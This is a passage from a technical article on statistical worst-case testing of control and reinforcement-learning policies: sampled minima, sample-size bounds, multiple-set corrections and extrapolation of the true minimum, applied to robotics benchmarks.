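The share of successes can also rise as a set grows, unlike the worst case of a fixed policy. If the set is centred on a peg of 0.0210 and has a width of 0.0005, essentially none of the pegs fit the near hole and N's success rate is zero. At a width of 0.0015, a third of them fit. N's worst case is 0 at both widths.

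Reusing simulations across radii can greatly reduce the number needed to draw such a curve. In one example with three uncertain parameters, Chen, Zhou and Aravena used 100 radii and 26,492 samples for each, enough to keep the error in P below 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. Sampling each radius separately would have required about 2.6 million simulations. But a uniform draw from a large set that lands in a smaller one is also a uniform draw from the smaller one, so they started with the largest set and reused the results. This took roughly 65,000 simulations, about one for every 41 in the ordinary method. A tester can do the same with a policy that does not take the set as an input. A policy that does take it as an input needs new rollouts for each width, because it may act differently.

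For a control policy, the requirement could be a minimum acceptable return. A tester could also plot the sampled minimum and mean against the width. Either plot would let readers compare policies at a width that suits their own machine.

### The shape of the set

Two sets with the same centre and width can differ in shape. The table compares uniform samples from an ℓ1-ball, the shape that Xie and colleagues describe, with samples from a box, where every parameter can deviate by up to σ at once. Samples from the ball lie closer to the centre.

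| Number of parameters | Ball's volume as a share of the box's | Chance that a given parameter deviates by more than σ/2: box | Chance that a given parameter deviates by more than σ/2: ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 1/40,320 | 50% | 0.4% |

With three parameters, about 25 of 50 samples from the box have a torso mass more than σ/2 from the centre, compared with about six of 50 from the ball. With two parameters, both values deviate by more than σ/2 in a quarter of samples from the box but never in samples from the ball, because the ball limits the sum of the deviations to σ. If a policy fails only when the torso is much heavier and the joints are much stiffer than expected, a test on the box may find a failure that a test on the ball may be unable to find.

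The shape of the test sets also depends on the parameters' units. In peg insertion, the step-size factor has a range of 1, while the peg size has a range of 0.01. Without rescaling, a ball with a width of 0.1 would allow the peg size to deviate by ten times its range. Xie and colleagues presumably scaled the parameters or gave each its own width, but they don't explain this, so the exact shape is unclear.

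### Wider, wrong and changing sets

Xie and colleagues ran three further tests. The table shows the returns in two of them, both on half-cheetah, with standard errors over ten training seeds. In the first, they gave each policy the maximum set, which covers the full parameter range and so contains all the training contexts. In the other, they drew an uncertainty set at the start of each 500-step rollout and a new context from it every 50 steps.

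| Method | Maximum set | Context redrawn every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 3,619 ± 95 | 4,698 ± 31 |
| System ID | 3,608 ± 468 | 4,277 ± 341 |
| EPOpt | 1,516 ± 253 | not reported |
| Set-EPOpt | 3,360 ± 498 | 4,336 ± 247 |
| WCPG | 3,598 ± 339 | not reported |
| Set-WCPG | 3,055 ± 456 | 3,950 ± 486 |
| SIRSA | 4,281 ± 73 | 4,913 ± 65 |
| Oracle | 4,203 ± 91 | 4,580 ± 63 |

The paper doesn't say whether the figures for the maximum set are minima or means. All eight are closer to the sampled minima from the main half-cheetah test than to the sampled means, so they are probably minima. SIRSA leads Ensemble by 662 points, or 5.5 combined standard errors, compared with 1.2 standard errors in the main test. Its lead over System ID is still unclear, at 1.4 standard errors, because System ID's results vary widely between seeds. Set-EPOpt, which trained on many smaller sets, scored more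 than twice as high as EPOpt, even though EPOpt trained for exactly this range.

When the context changes within a rollout, each rollout passes through ten contexts, and good and bad ones partly cancel out. The return therefore measures how well a policy keeps up with changes more than it measures the policy's worst case. For most methods, the changes had little effect on return. SIRSA's return was 4,913, close to its sampled mean of 4,872 with fixed contexts, and Ensemble's was 4,698, compared with 4,714. The oracle's return fell more, from 4,851 to 4,580, possibly because it trained on contexts that stayed fixed for the whole rollout.

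The remaining test used misspecified sets, which exclude the true context. Xie and colleagues placed the true context at μ ± (1 + r)σ in every parameter, with r at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When r is small, these points lie just beyond the corners of a box but much further outside an ℓ1-ball. At r = 0.25, the deviations add up to 2.5σ with two parameters and 3.75σ with three. Even r = 0 would put the true context outside the ball, so if the sets really were ℓ1-balls, none of those tested was only slightly wrong.

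Xie and colleagues plot the average return at these points, not the minimum, and give no table of values. As r increased, the returns of Ensemble, Set-EPOpt and Set-WCPG fell faster than those of SIRSA and System ID. The last two methods keep updating their estimates of the context, and these estimates can move outside the initial set. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) report a related result in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, where policies that inferred the context often extrapolated better than policies that received it directly. But a context outside the given set can still lie well inside the training range, so the misspecified sets mainly test whether a policy can recover from wrong information.

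## What does the lowest of K returns say about the true worst case?

A tester who has chosen an uncertainty set still sees only K of its contexts. We first consider what the lowest of their returns implies about the rest of the set when each context always gives the same return, so that one rollout is enough to learn J(c). Random returns weaken some of the conclusions, and we discuss them later.

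Each of the K returns is then the value of J somewhere in the set, so the sampled minimum either equals the true worst case or is too high. Likewise, the average of sampled minima over 20 sets can't be lower than the average of the 20 true worst cases.

Bad results are therefore more conclusive than good ones. If policy N, which always uses the near box, gets a return of 0 on one of 50 pegs, its true worst case is no better than 0. Even if it gets 35 on all 50, it may still get 0 on some untested size.

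### Why control engineers began to sample

By the 1990s, control engineers knew that calculating the exact worst case is NP-hard for many types of uncertain control system. Grand-Clément later showed a similar result for a fixed policy. Engineers could replace the uncertainty with a larger set that was easier to analyse, but the resulting guarantee was often far too cautious.

Khargonekar and Tikku (1996) and Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1996), in separate conference papers, independently worked out how many random samples a tester needs for a reliable estimate. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008), which dates from 1997, describes this history and extends the result. Khargonekar and Tikku argued that the difficulty came from the worst-case question itself, so engineers needed to ask a different one. Sampling replaces the NP-hard problem of finding the lowest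 return in the set with the question of how much of the set gives a lower return than the lowest one found.

The physical parameters do not have to be random for this to work. A robot's mass, for example, may be fixed but unknown. The probabilities come from the tester drawing the contexts at random.

*Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2018) compared sampling with guaranteed bounds on models of a French satellite. Engineers can't precisely measure the satellite's inertia or the vibration of its long appendages on the ground. For one controller on the simplest model, which has three uncertain parameters, a deterministic method guaranteed that the peak response of the reaction wheels would not exceed 0.36. The highest peak among the random samples was 0.13. High values are bad here, so sampling errs by underestimating the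 worst case. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two figures. For the largest model, the deterministic method found no bound, but sampling still produced an estimate.

### The guarantee, step by step

Choose a small fraction ε, such as 5 per cent. The argument has four steps.

1. Before drawing anything, imagine ranking all the contexts in the set from the lowest return to the highest, and marking the worst ones until the marked region fills a fraction ε of the set. The tester doesn't know where this region is, only that it exists.
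2. A random draw misses the marked region with probability 1 − ε.
3. K independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^K.
4. If at least one draw hits the region, the sampled minimum is no higher than the return at that draw. Any context with a return below the sampled minimum ranks even lower, so it also lies in the marked region. Such contexts therefore fill at most a fraction ε of the set.

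The chance that more than a fraction ε of the set does worse than the sampled minimum is thus at most (1 − ε)^K. The marking has to come before the draw because the region below the sampled minimum depends on which contexts the tester drew, so step 3 would not apply to it directly.

To keep the chance of a false claim to at most δ, the tester needs (1 − ε)^K ≤ δ, which gives

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

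Chen and Zhou write the guarantee as one probability inside another:

Prob{ Prob{ J(c) < sampled minimum } ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^K.

The inner probability is the chance that one new context c, drawn from the same set, does worse, which equals the share of the set that does worse. The outer probability is over the K draws in the test. If many testers each drew their own K contexts and made this claim with δ = 0.05, on average at least 95 per cent of them would be right.

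Earlier theory assumed that returns vary continuously over the set, so that no single return takes up a noticeable share of it. Policy N breaks this assumption, because over the full range of peg sizes it earns 0 on 20 per cent of the set and 35 on the rest. Chen and Zhou prove that the inequality still holds in such cases. If F(x) is the share of the set with a return of at most x, its two sides are equal exactly when F takes values above ε that are arbitrarily close to ε. If F jumps over ε, the guarantee is more cautious than necessary.

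For N, F jumps from 0 to 0.2. The claim that at most 5.8 per cent of the set does worse than the sampled minimum can fail only if all 50 draws miss the large pegs, making that minimum 35. This has probability 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, far below the 5 per cent that the general formula allows. The formula therefore always gives enough samples, but sometimes more than necessary.

### How many samples are enough?

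With K = 50 and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 per cent. At that confidence, returns are at least as high as the sampled minimum on at least 94.2 per cent of the set. The table gives the number of samples needed for other values of ε and confidence levels.

| Share allowed to do worse (ε) | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 132 |
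| 5% | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more samples, but dividing ε by ten takes roughly ten times as many. At 95 per cent confidence, ε is approximately 3/K.

These figures allow for an unlucky sample. If returns vary continuously, the share of the set with returns below the sampled minimum averages 1/(K + 1), or about 2 per cent for K = 50.

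A tester who doesn't want the result to rest on a single extreme context can use the second-lowest return instead. With K = 50, the corresponding claim is that at most 9.1 per cent of the set does worse. Chen and Zhou recommend considering a less extreme value when a few samples are far more extreme than the others, but their numerical example greatly understates how much this weakens the guarantee. With 8,000 samples and ε = 0.1 per cent, they report a confidence of 99.966 per cent for the most extreme value and 99.951 per cent for the 101st most extreme. The second figure can't be right, because the claim would require at least 101 samples to come from the most extreme 0.1 per cent of the set, where a tester would expect about eight. Their formula gives a confidence of practically zero. To keep the confidence they state, ε would have to rise to about 1.7 per cent.

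### The number of uncertain parameters

The derivation doesn't use the number of parameters, so fifty draws give the same ε for peg insertion, with two uncertain parameters, as for half-cheetah, with three, and would give the same ε for a robot with 30. A deterministic method that has to check every corner of a box-shaped set must check 2^n corners for n parameters, which is 256 for eight parameters and over a billion for 30.

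A system with more parts can still take longer to simulate or analyse for each sample. In the satellite study, the computing time with a controller designed from samples rose from 160 seconds for the smallest model to 16,387 seconds for the largest.

The meaning of ε also changes as parameters are added. With one parameter, the outermost tenth at one end of the range is 10 per cent of the set, and at least one of 50 draws will almost certainly land in it. With three parameters, the corner where all three are in their outermost tenth is only 0.1 per cent of the set. If a policy fails only in that corner, 50 draws will miss the failure 95 per cent of the time.

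### Several test sets at once

The 5.8 per cent applies to one policy on one set, but Xie and colleagues tested each policy on 20 sets. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the 20 is false can be as high as 64 per cent.

The usual correction is a union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. To be 95 per cent confident in all 20 claims together, the tester allows each claim a failure chance of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With K = 50, ε then rises to 1 − 0.0025^(1/50), or 11.3 per cent. Drawing 100 contexts from each set instead of 50 would bring it back to 5.8 per cent.

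The union bound does not require the claims to be independent, so it also holds for several policies tested on the same contexts. The next table applies it to the full comparison on one task, with 95 per cent confidence that every claim in the row is true.

| What the claims cover | Number of sampled minima | ε with K = 50 | K needed for ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, one set | 1 | 5.8% | 59 |
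| One policy, 20 sets | 20 | 11.3% | 117 |
| Ten policies, 20 sets | 200 | 15.3% | 162 |
| Ten policies from each of eight methods, 20 sets | 1,600 | 18.7% | 203 |

All these claims are about individual sampled minima. Xie and colleagues' results table contains only averages of these minima, so a reader can't infer anything about a particular set from a figure such as SIRSA's 4,146 in half-cheetah.

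Pooling the 20 sets and taking the lowest of all 1,000 returns gives a lower and therefore safer figure, but the resulting claim is about the sets as a whole. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.3 per cent of the contexts in the pooled sets have a lower return. Those contexts could all belong to one set, where they would make up 6 per cent.

Neither approach gives a bound for a 21st set. But if the tester drew the 20 centres at random, each set's sampled minimum is itself a random draw, and the same formula applies with K = 20. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 13.9 per cent of new sets would have a sampled minimum below the lowest of the 20. A claim about unseen sets therefore depends more on the number of sets than on the number of contexts in each.

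### A bound on how many contexts are worse, not on how much worse

Suppose the pegs range from 0.0144 to 0.0206, or 0.0031 either side of 0.0175. Only those above 0.0205 fail to fit the near hole, and they make up 1.6 per cent of the set. Fifty draws miss all of them 44 per cent of the time. Policy N's lowest sampled return is then 35, although its true worst case is 0. It is still true that at most 5.8 per cent of the set does worse than 35.

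*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) shows the same thing in a less artificial setting. Three simulated robots had to cross a shared space without colliding. A run scored above zero only if the robots stayed at least 0.15 metres apart and came within 0.1 metres of their goals in 30 seconds. The researchers chose ε = 2.75 per cent and a confidence of 99.9999 per cent, which requires 496 samples, and ran the controller from 500 random combinations of starting positions and goals.

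The lowest score in the first test was 0.0103, so all 500 runs succeeded. In 20,000 further runs, 0.13 per cent scored lower. Akella and colleagues then repeated the whole test 50 times. The share of runs below the sampled minimum never exceeded 1.14 per cent, so the guarantee held every time, but the sampled minimum fell as low as −2.26. One tester could therefore have truthfully reported that every run succeeded, while another testing the same controller reported that a run failed badly. The minimum of 0.0103 in the first test did not show how bad a failure could be.

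They also repeated the experiment with six robots, which doubled the number of starting positions and goals. They again used 500 samples per test, and the share below the sampled minimum stayed under 1.46 per cent.

Whether a bound on the share is good enough depends on the purpose. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (2023) uses the same inequality to choose control decisions, where a lower value is better. With known confidence, the best of N random decisions is at least as good as all but a fraction ε of the alternatives. A designer may be satisfied with a decision in the best 1 per cent. But a safety engineer looking for the worst context needs more than one in the worst 1 per cent, because the rest of that 1 per cent may include one that wrecks the arm.

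Bounding the size of the gap takes more information. For example, *Bounding Optimality Gaps for Non-Convex Optimization Problems* (2023) calculates the gap on R randomly chosen problems of the same type and uses the largest to bound the gap on a new one. By the reasoning above, the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)^R. For a control policy, the tester would first have to find the true worst case in R other uncertainty sets, which is the kind of calculation they were trying to avoid.

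A known lower limit on returns also helps to bound the average and the conditional value-at-risk, though it can't improve the bound on the worst case. In the peg task, no return is below 0. If all 50 pegs give 35, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 5.8 per cent of the set earns less. Even if all of those pegs earned 0, the average over the set would be at least 32.9. By the same reasoning, the conditional value-at-risk for the worst quarter of the set would be at least 26.8. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) also uses a limit on the worst possible outcome to bound the conditional value-at-risk from samples.

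### What the test has to get right

The K contexts must be independent random draws from the distribution the claim refers to. If the draws are uniform, the claim is about shares of the set's volume, which can differ from shares of the machines a factory will build. If real contexts are up to three times as common in some regions as they are under uniform sampling, the 5.8 per cent becomes 17.4 per cent.

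Uniform sampling isn't always cautious, either. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo that applies when deviations are equally likely in all directions and large ones are no more likely than small ones. The chance that the system meets a requirement is then at least the lowest share of successes at any radius up to the full width of the set. Testing uniformly at the full width alone is not enough, because the share of successes can be lower in a smaller set, as it was for the pegs centred on 0.0210.

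Chen and Zhou (1999), in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, recommend sampling from an oddly shaped set by drawing from a simpler set that contains it and discarding whatever falls outside, until K contexts remain. The formula for K stays the same. With three parameters, an ℓ1-ball fills a sixth of the surrounding box, so 50 contexts take about 300 draws. The discarded draws take almost no computation because the tester doesn't simulate them. If the tester fixes the total number of draws in advance, the number that land in the ball is random, and the calculation has to include the ball's share of the box.

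The policy must also be fixed before the 50 test contexts are drawn. A policy trained on those contexts could do well on them and badly elsewhere, so its sampled minimum would guarantee nothing. Choosing between finished policies weakens the guarantee less. If a designer tests four policies on the same 50 contexts and keeps the one with the highest sampled minimum, the claim has to hold for all four, which raises ε from 5.8 to 8.4 per cent. SIRSA and System ID update their estimates during a rollout, but they still count as fixed policies if they carry nothing over from one rollout to the next.

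Meeting these conditions can be hard outside a simulator. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) notes that the disturbances a robot experiences may depend on the actions its controller chooses, so changing the controller can also change their distribution. Ensuring that all samples come from the same distribution can take considerable effort or be impossible, and the paper describes estimation under shifting distributions as an open problem.

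### Guarantees for learned policies

The tester sets the context in a simulator but may not know what it is on a real machine. For example, a drone that flies on 300 different days meets 300 wind conditions, and nobody has to measure them or specify an uncertainty set. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends the guarantee to this situation, where the environments come from an unknown distribution and the tester learns about each one only by running the system in it.

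They generated 600 environments for most tasks, trained policies on half and kept the other half for verification, so the policies were fixed before the test. One of their two training methods was reinforcement learning for the worst training environment. In each verification environment, they estimated the transition probabilities from up to a million runs. From these they calculated a lower bound on the policy's performance that was correct with a probability of at least 99.99 per cent. They used the lowest of the 300 bounds in place of the sampled minimum. Their theorem raises ε to allow for a few of the bounds being wrong.

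The table shows the results for four tasks at 99 per cent confidence. In the first three, performance is the probability of completing the task safely, and in the betting game it is the expected winnings. The last column comes from 1,000 new environments.

| Task | Lowest true performance in verification | Guaranteed performance | Bound on the share that does worse | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
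| Drone navigation | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |

Schnitzer and colleagues had to estimate the 300 performances. If they had known them exactly, the simple formula would have given 1.5 per cent instead of 2.7. The observed shares are close to 1/301, or 0.3 per cent, the theoretical average for the lowest of 300 continuous values.

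They also tried discarding the worst environments to guarantee higher performance for the rest. Discarding five of the 300 raised the bound on the share of environments that do worse than guaranteed to 5.2 per cent, and discarding ten raised it to 7.5 per cent. For the drone, the observed shares rose to 2.3 and 5.7 per cent, so the bound was no longer very cautious after ten discards.

The test problems have from seven to about 81,000 states, which makes them much simpler than a simulated robot with contact and friction. But the theorem works with any method that gives a lower bound on performance with a known confidence. For tasks of fixed length, some of these methods need only the results of repeated runs, so the approach could in principle cover the tasks that Xie and colleagues used.

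*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), a more recent paper by the same researchers, bounds the worst case itself instead of a share of environments. It considers a single environment whose parameters are fixed but unknown. For example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and its chance of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. Observations at each position give a confidence interval for this sum, which rules out some pairs of reliabilities. By a union bound over all the intervals, the region of pairs consistent with every interval contains the true pair with probability at least 1 − δ.

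The policy's worst case over that region is then a lower bound on its performance in the real environment, with no fraction ε left out. This requires a known formula for how the parameters affect every transition, which robot simulators don't usually provide. Finding the best policy for the region is also NP-hard in general, because the same parameters affect many transitions. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the region's set of possible transition probabilities to make the problem manageable. The guarantee still holds, but the bound is looser.

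## How does the estimate change with the number of samples?

When we test more contexts, the sampled mean varies less but stays centred on the same value, while the sampled minimum tends to fall. As in the previous section, we assume that each context always gives the same return.

### The minimum falls and the mean stays put

If a tester has 50 returns and adds a 51st, the new return either becomes the minimum or leaves it unchanged. The expected sampled minimum therefore can't rise with K. To see how fast it falls, let F(x) again be the share of the set with a return of at most x. All K draws exceed x with probability (1 − F(x))^K, so one more draw lowers the expected minimum by

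∫ F(x) (1 − F(x))^K dx.

The expected gap between the lowest sampled return and the true worst case shrinks with every draw, and it is zero only if almost the whole parameter set gives the same return. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves a similar result for reporting the maximum of several noisy skill estimates. If the estimates vary at all, the expected best of two or more is higher than the expected value of one.

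The sampled mean is an unbiased estimate of the average over the set for any number of sampled pegs K. Its standard error is s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of returns across the set. For policy N, which earns 35 on four fifths of the pegs and 0 on the rest, s is 14, so the standard error is 2.0 with 50 sampled pegs and 1.0 with 200.

Two papers that use different numbers of samples, K, report comparable means but not comparable minima. In half-cheetah, Xie and colleagues report a sampled mean of 4,872 and a sampled minimum of 4,146 for SIRSA, with K = 50. If the returns within each set are normally distributed, the expected minimum is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean for K = 10, 2.25 for K = 50 and 2.75 for K = 200. The published figures then imply a standard deviation of about 323, so the same policy would have a sampled minimum of about 4,375 with K = 10 and 3,985 with K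 = 200. Ensemble's minimum was 3,988 with K = 50, so a reader who compared it with SIRSA's minimum at K = 200 would see almost no difference.

### One parameter

How far the sampled minimum lies above the true worst case depends on the shape of J. Suppose the return rises in a straight line as one parameter x goes from 0 to 1, and measure the return as a fraction of its range, so that J = J_min + x. The gap between the sampled minimum and J_min is then the smallest of K uniform draws. It exceeds t with probability (1 − t)^K, and its expected value is

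∫₀¹ (1 − t)^K dt = 1/(K + 1).

With K = 50, the expected gap is 2 per cent of the range. If a robot's return fell steadily from 5,000 to 4,000 as its torso got heavier, the sampled minimum would average about 4,020. The gap varies a lot between tests, with a standard deviation of almost 2 per cent, but it exceeds 5.8 per cent in only one test in 20.

In this case the minimum is easier to estimate than the mean. With K = 50, the standard error of the sampled mean is 4.1 per cent of the range, twice the expected gap between the sampled minimum and the true one. Drawing four times as many contexts halves the standard error but cuts the gap to about a quarter.

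### Several parameters

The gap shrinks much more slowly if several parameters have to be bad at once. Let x₁ to x_d be uniform between 0 and 1, and let

J = J_min + max(x₁, …, x_d).

The return is close to J_min only if every parameter is close to 0. The contexts within t of the minimum form a cube with sides of length t and volume t^d, so the expected gap is

∫₀¹ (1 − t^d)^K dt ≈ Γ(1 + 1/d) K^(−1/d).

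The gamma function Γ contributes a factor between 0.88 and 1, so K^(−1/d) determines how fast the gap shrinks. The table gives the expected gap when the return has a range of 1.

| K | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

With eight parameters, the average return over the set is 0.89 above the true minimum, and the lowest of 50 returns is still 0.58 above it. Halving the 0.58 gap would take about 256 times as many contexts. Half-cheetah may have eight parameters, because Xie and colleagues list three kinds of uncertain parameter but mark one of them, joint failure, as "x6". The total is eight if each of the six joints has its own failure probability.

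Only parameters that affect the return count towards d. If a robot's return depends only on its torso mass, the one-parameter result applies no matter how many other parameters vary. The gap also shrinks faster if the return has a smooth minimum inside the set instead of a minimum at a corner. Near a smooth minimum, the return rises with the square of the distance from it, so the gap shrinks as K^(−2/d).

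### The volume guarantee and the gap in return

The gap in return depends on d, but the previous section's bound on the share of the set that does worse does not. (The number of adjustable parameters does matter when a designer uses the samples to choose a controller. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a bound for convex design problems. With ten adjustable parameters, it requires 380 samples for a share of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 59 for testing a finished controller.)

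Both results are correct because they measure different distances. With K = 50, the contexts with returns below the sampled minimum fill about 2 per cent of the set on average, whatever d is. In one dimension, that is an interval of length 0.02. In eight dimensions, a cube of the same volume has sides of length 0.61, because 0.61⁸ is about 0.02. The missed region, though small in volume, extends over more than half the range of every parameter, so the return can fall a long way within it.

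*Application of Statistical Learning Control to the Design of a Fixed-Order Controller* (Ariola, Koltchinskii and Abdallah, 2012) defines two meanings of "near the minimum". An approximate near minimum is within a chosen amount of the true minimum. A probable near minimum is no higher than the lowest value that remains after excluding some region of small volume. Random sampling can find only a probable near minimum with known confidence.

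Their own example is a search for a good controller instead of a bad context, but the mathematics is the same. They drew 3,688 random controllers for a flexible beam, enough to claim that at most 0.1 per cent of all candidates would do better than the best one found, apart from errors in estimating how well each candidate performs. But only 15 of the 3,688, or 0.4 per cent, met a basic performance requirement, so the 0.1 per cent that might do better could be about a quarter of all the acceptable controllers.

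### A small region of failures

In the previous examples, the return declined steadily towards its minimum. Suppose instead that policy A returns 100 on 98 per cent of the set and 0 on the remaining 2 per cent, while policy B returns 80 everywhere. A has a higher average return than B (98 against 80) but a lower worst case (0 against 80).

A's sampled minimum is 100 if all K draws miss the failure region, which happens with probability 0.98^K. Otherwise it is 0.

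| K | Chance that A's sampled minimum is 100 | A's expected sampled minimum | Standard deviation of A's sampled minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 81.7 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 36.4 | 48.1 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 13.1 |

B's sampled minimum is always 80. With ten draws, a tester would usually conclude wrongly that A has the better worst case, and A's expected sampled minimum is slightly higher than B's. With 50 draws, the ranking is still wrong in 36 per cent of tests. The spread of A's sampled minimum is larger at K = 50 than at K = 10, so unlike the standard error of the mean, it doesn't necessarily shrink as K grows.

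Averaging over many test sets helps rank the policies correctly. If all 20 test sets contain such a region and K = 50, A's average sampled minimum exceeds 80 only if at least 17 of the 20 samples miss it, which has a probability of about 1 in 90,000. But with K = 10, A still ranks ahead of B 49 per cent of the time and ties with it another 21 per cent.

The average is also a poor estimate of A's true worst case. With K = 50, the average is about 36, with a standard error of 11, while the true worst case is 0. Adding more sets or training more policies like A would reduce the standard error but wouldn't move the average closer to 0. Only a larger K reduces this bias, and a standard error calculated across sets or training seeds doesn't include it.

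### Comparing tests with different K

A tester with a large sample can estimate what the minimum would have been with a smaller one. Suppose policy A is run in 50 contexts and fails in one, with a return of 0 there and 100 in the others. A random selection of ten of those contexts includes the failure with probability 10/50, so the average minimum over all possible selections is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80. The tester can compare this average with a minimum that someone else obtained from ten contexts.

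In general, sort the K returns from lowest to highest and call them r₁ to r_K. The return r_i is the lowest in a selection of k contexts if the selection contains it and k − 1 of the K − i contexts ranked above it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

U_k = Σ r_i × C(K − i, k − 1) / C(K, k), summed from i = 1 to K − k + 1.

For K = 50 and k = 10, the three lowest returns have weights of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. U_k is the sampled mean when k = 1, because all returns then have the same weight, and the sampled minimum when k = K. A plot of U_k against k therefore runs from the reported mean to the reported minimum, and two such curves can be compared at any k up to the smaller sample size.

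Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, studied the same problem for maxima. They wanted to know how good the best of n training runs would be, given the results of a larger number of runs. They compared three estimators, which translate to minima as follows:

- U averages over selections without repeats, as above, and is correct on average.
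- V allows the same context to occur more than once in a selection. A selection then tends to contain fewer different contexts, so the estimated minimum is too high on average.
- W also allows repeats but ignores the order of the draws, which raises the estimate further.

In the example with one failure among 50 contexts, the estimates for k = 10 are 80 with U, 81.7 with V and 83.1 with W. Repeated resampling with replacement (the bootstrap) also approaches V. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) derives V from the bootstrap to estimate expected performance at a given tuning budget, and gives a formula for its variance.

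Dodge and colleagues recommend V. In simulations with samples of 30, U had no bias but varied most from sample to sample, while V had the smallest mean squared error. They also repeatedly compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 results each, drawn from 100 real training runs per classifier. U picked the worse classifier more often than V or W did, but in this comparison they set n equal to the full sample size, where U is the highest observed result. With 100 results, the three estimators' curves were very similar.

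U is better than V for comparing a large test with someone else's smaller one, because it has the same expected value as the smaller test's sampled minimum. If a tester runs policy A in 200 contexts and calculates the estimate for k = 50, U averages 36.4, the same as the minimum of 50 new draws, while V averages 40.9. Because U uses the larger sample, it also varies less, with a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 48 for the minimum of 50 new draws.

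This method only works for values of k up to K, so it can't estimate the minimum over 200 contexts from a set of 50. It also needs the individual returns, or at least the lowest ones from each set, which a table of average minima doesn't provide. If a test uses several sets, the tester should calculate U_k for each set and then average the results.

### Estimating the true minimum from the lowest returns

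Extrapolating beyond K samples requires an assumption about the returns that the sample missed. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, assumes that returns near the true minimum follow a regular pattern. For example, the share of the parameter set with returns within t of the minimum might be roughly proportional to t^a, where a is 1 in the one-parameter example and d in the cube. The gap between the sampled and true minimum then shrinks as K^(−1/a).

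The distance between the lowest two returns, r₁ and r₂, gives a clue to the size of the gap. In the one-parameter example, the expected distance from J_min to r₁ is the same as from r₁ to r₂. The tester can therefore subtract r₂ − r₁ from r₁ to get an estimate that is correct on average. For other exponents, the estimate becomes

r₁ − a(r₂ − r₁).

The correction removes the bias but adds random error. With one parameter and *K* = 50, the root-mean-square error is 2.7 per cent of the range with or without the correction. With eight parameters, the expected distance between the lowest two returns is 0.07, which the tester must multiply by eight. The resulting estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.58, as large as the gap it should correct. More complex methods reduce the random error by fitting a curve to many low returns instead of two, but they usually have to estimate *a* from the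 same data, which adds error.

Endpoint estimation is therefore most useful when K is large, few parameters affect the return, and the return changes smoothly all the way to its minimum. A robot that gradually slows down as its joints get stiffer might meet these conditions, but one that falls over beyond a certain stiffness doesn't, because its return drops abruptly at that point.

Suppose we change Policy A slightly, so that its returns outside the failure region are spread evenly between 90 and 100. If all 50 draws miss the failure region, the lowest two returns will be around 90.2 and 90.4, and the estimated endpoint will be 90, although the true minimum is 0. If one draw hits the region, the lowest two returns will be 0 and about 90.2, and the same formula will give −90. The successful contexts contain no information about how the policy fails, so no curve fitted to them can reveal how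 low the return falls. The volume guarantee from the previous section still holds.

### Choosing K

No sample size rules out every hidden failure, so the tester has to decide how small a failure region is worth finding. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* uses the term "bad set" for the parameters whose performance is worse than a chosen level. If the smallest bad set that matters fills a share p of the uncertainty set, the formula from the previous section, with p in place of ε, gives the K needed to hit it at least once with a chosen probability. For a 95 per cent chance, K is roughly 3/p. Policy A's failure region fills 2 per cent of the uncertainty set, so the tester needs 149 contexts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it and 228 for a 99 per cent chance.

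The share depends on the distribution the tester samples from. The same paper defines two worst-case criteria for choosing a distribution when the true one is unknown, and proves that the uniform distribution is optimal under both.

A designer can often estimate p by considering which parameters would have to be extreme at the same time for the policy to fail. The table covers the case where the parameter set is a box and the policy fails only when each of these parameters is in the worst fifth of its range.

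| Parameters that must be extreme together | Share of the set (p) | K for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
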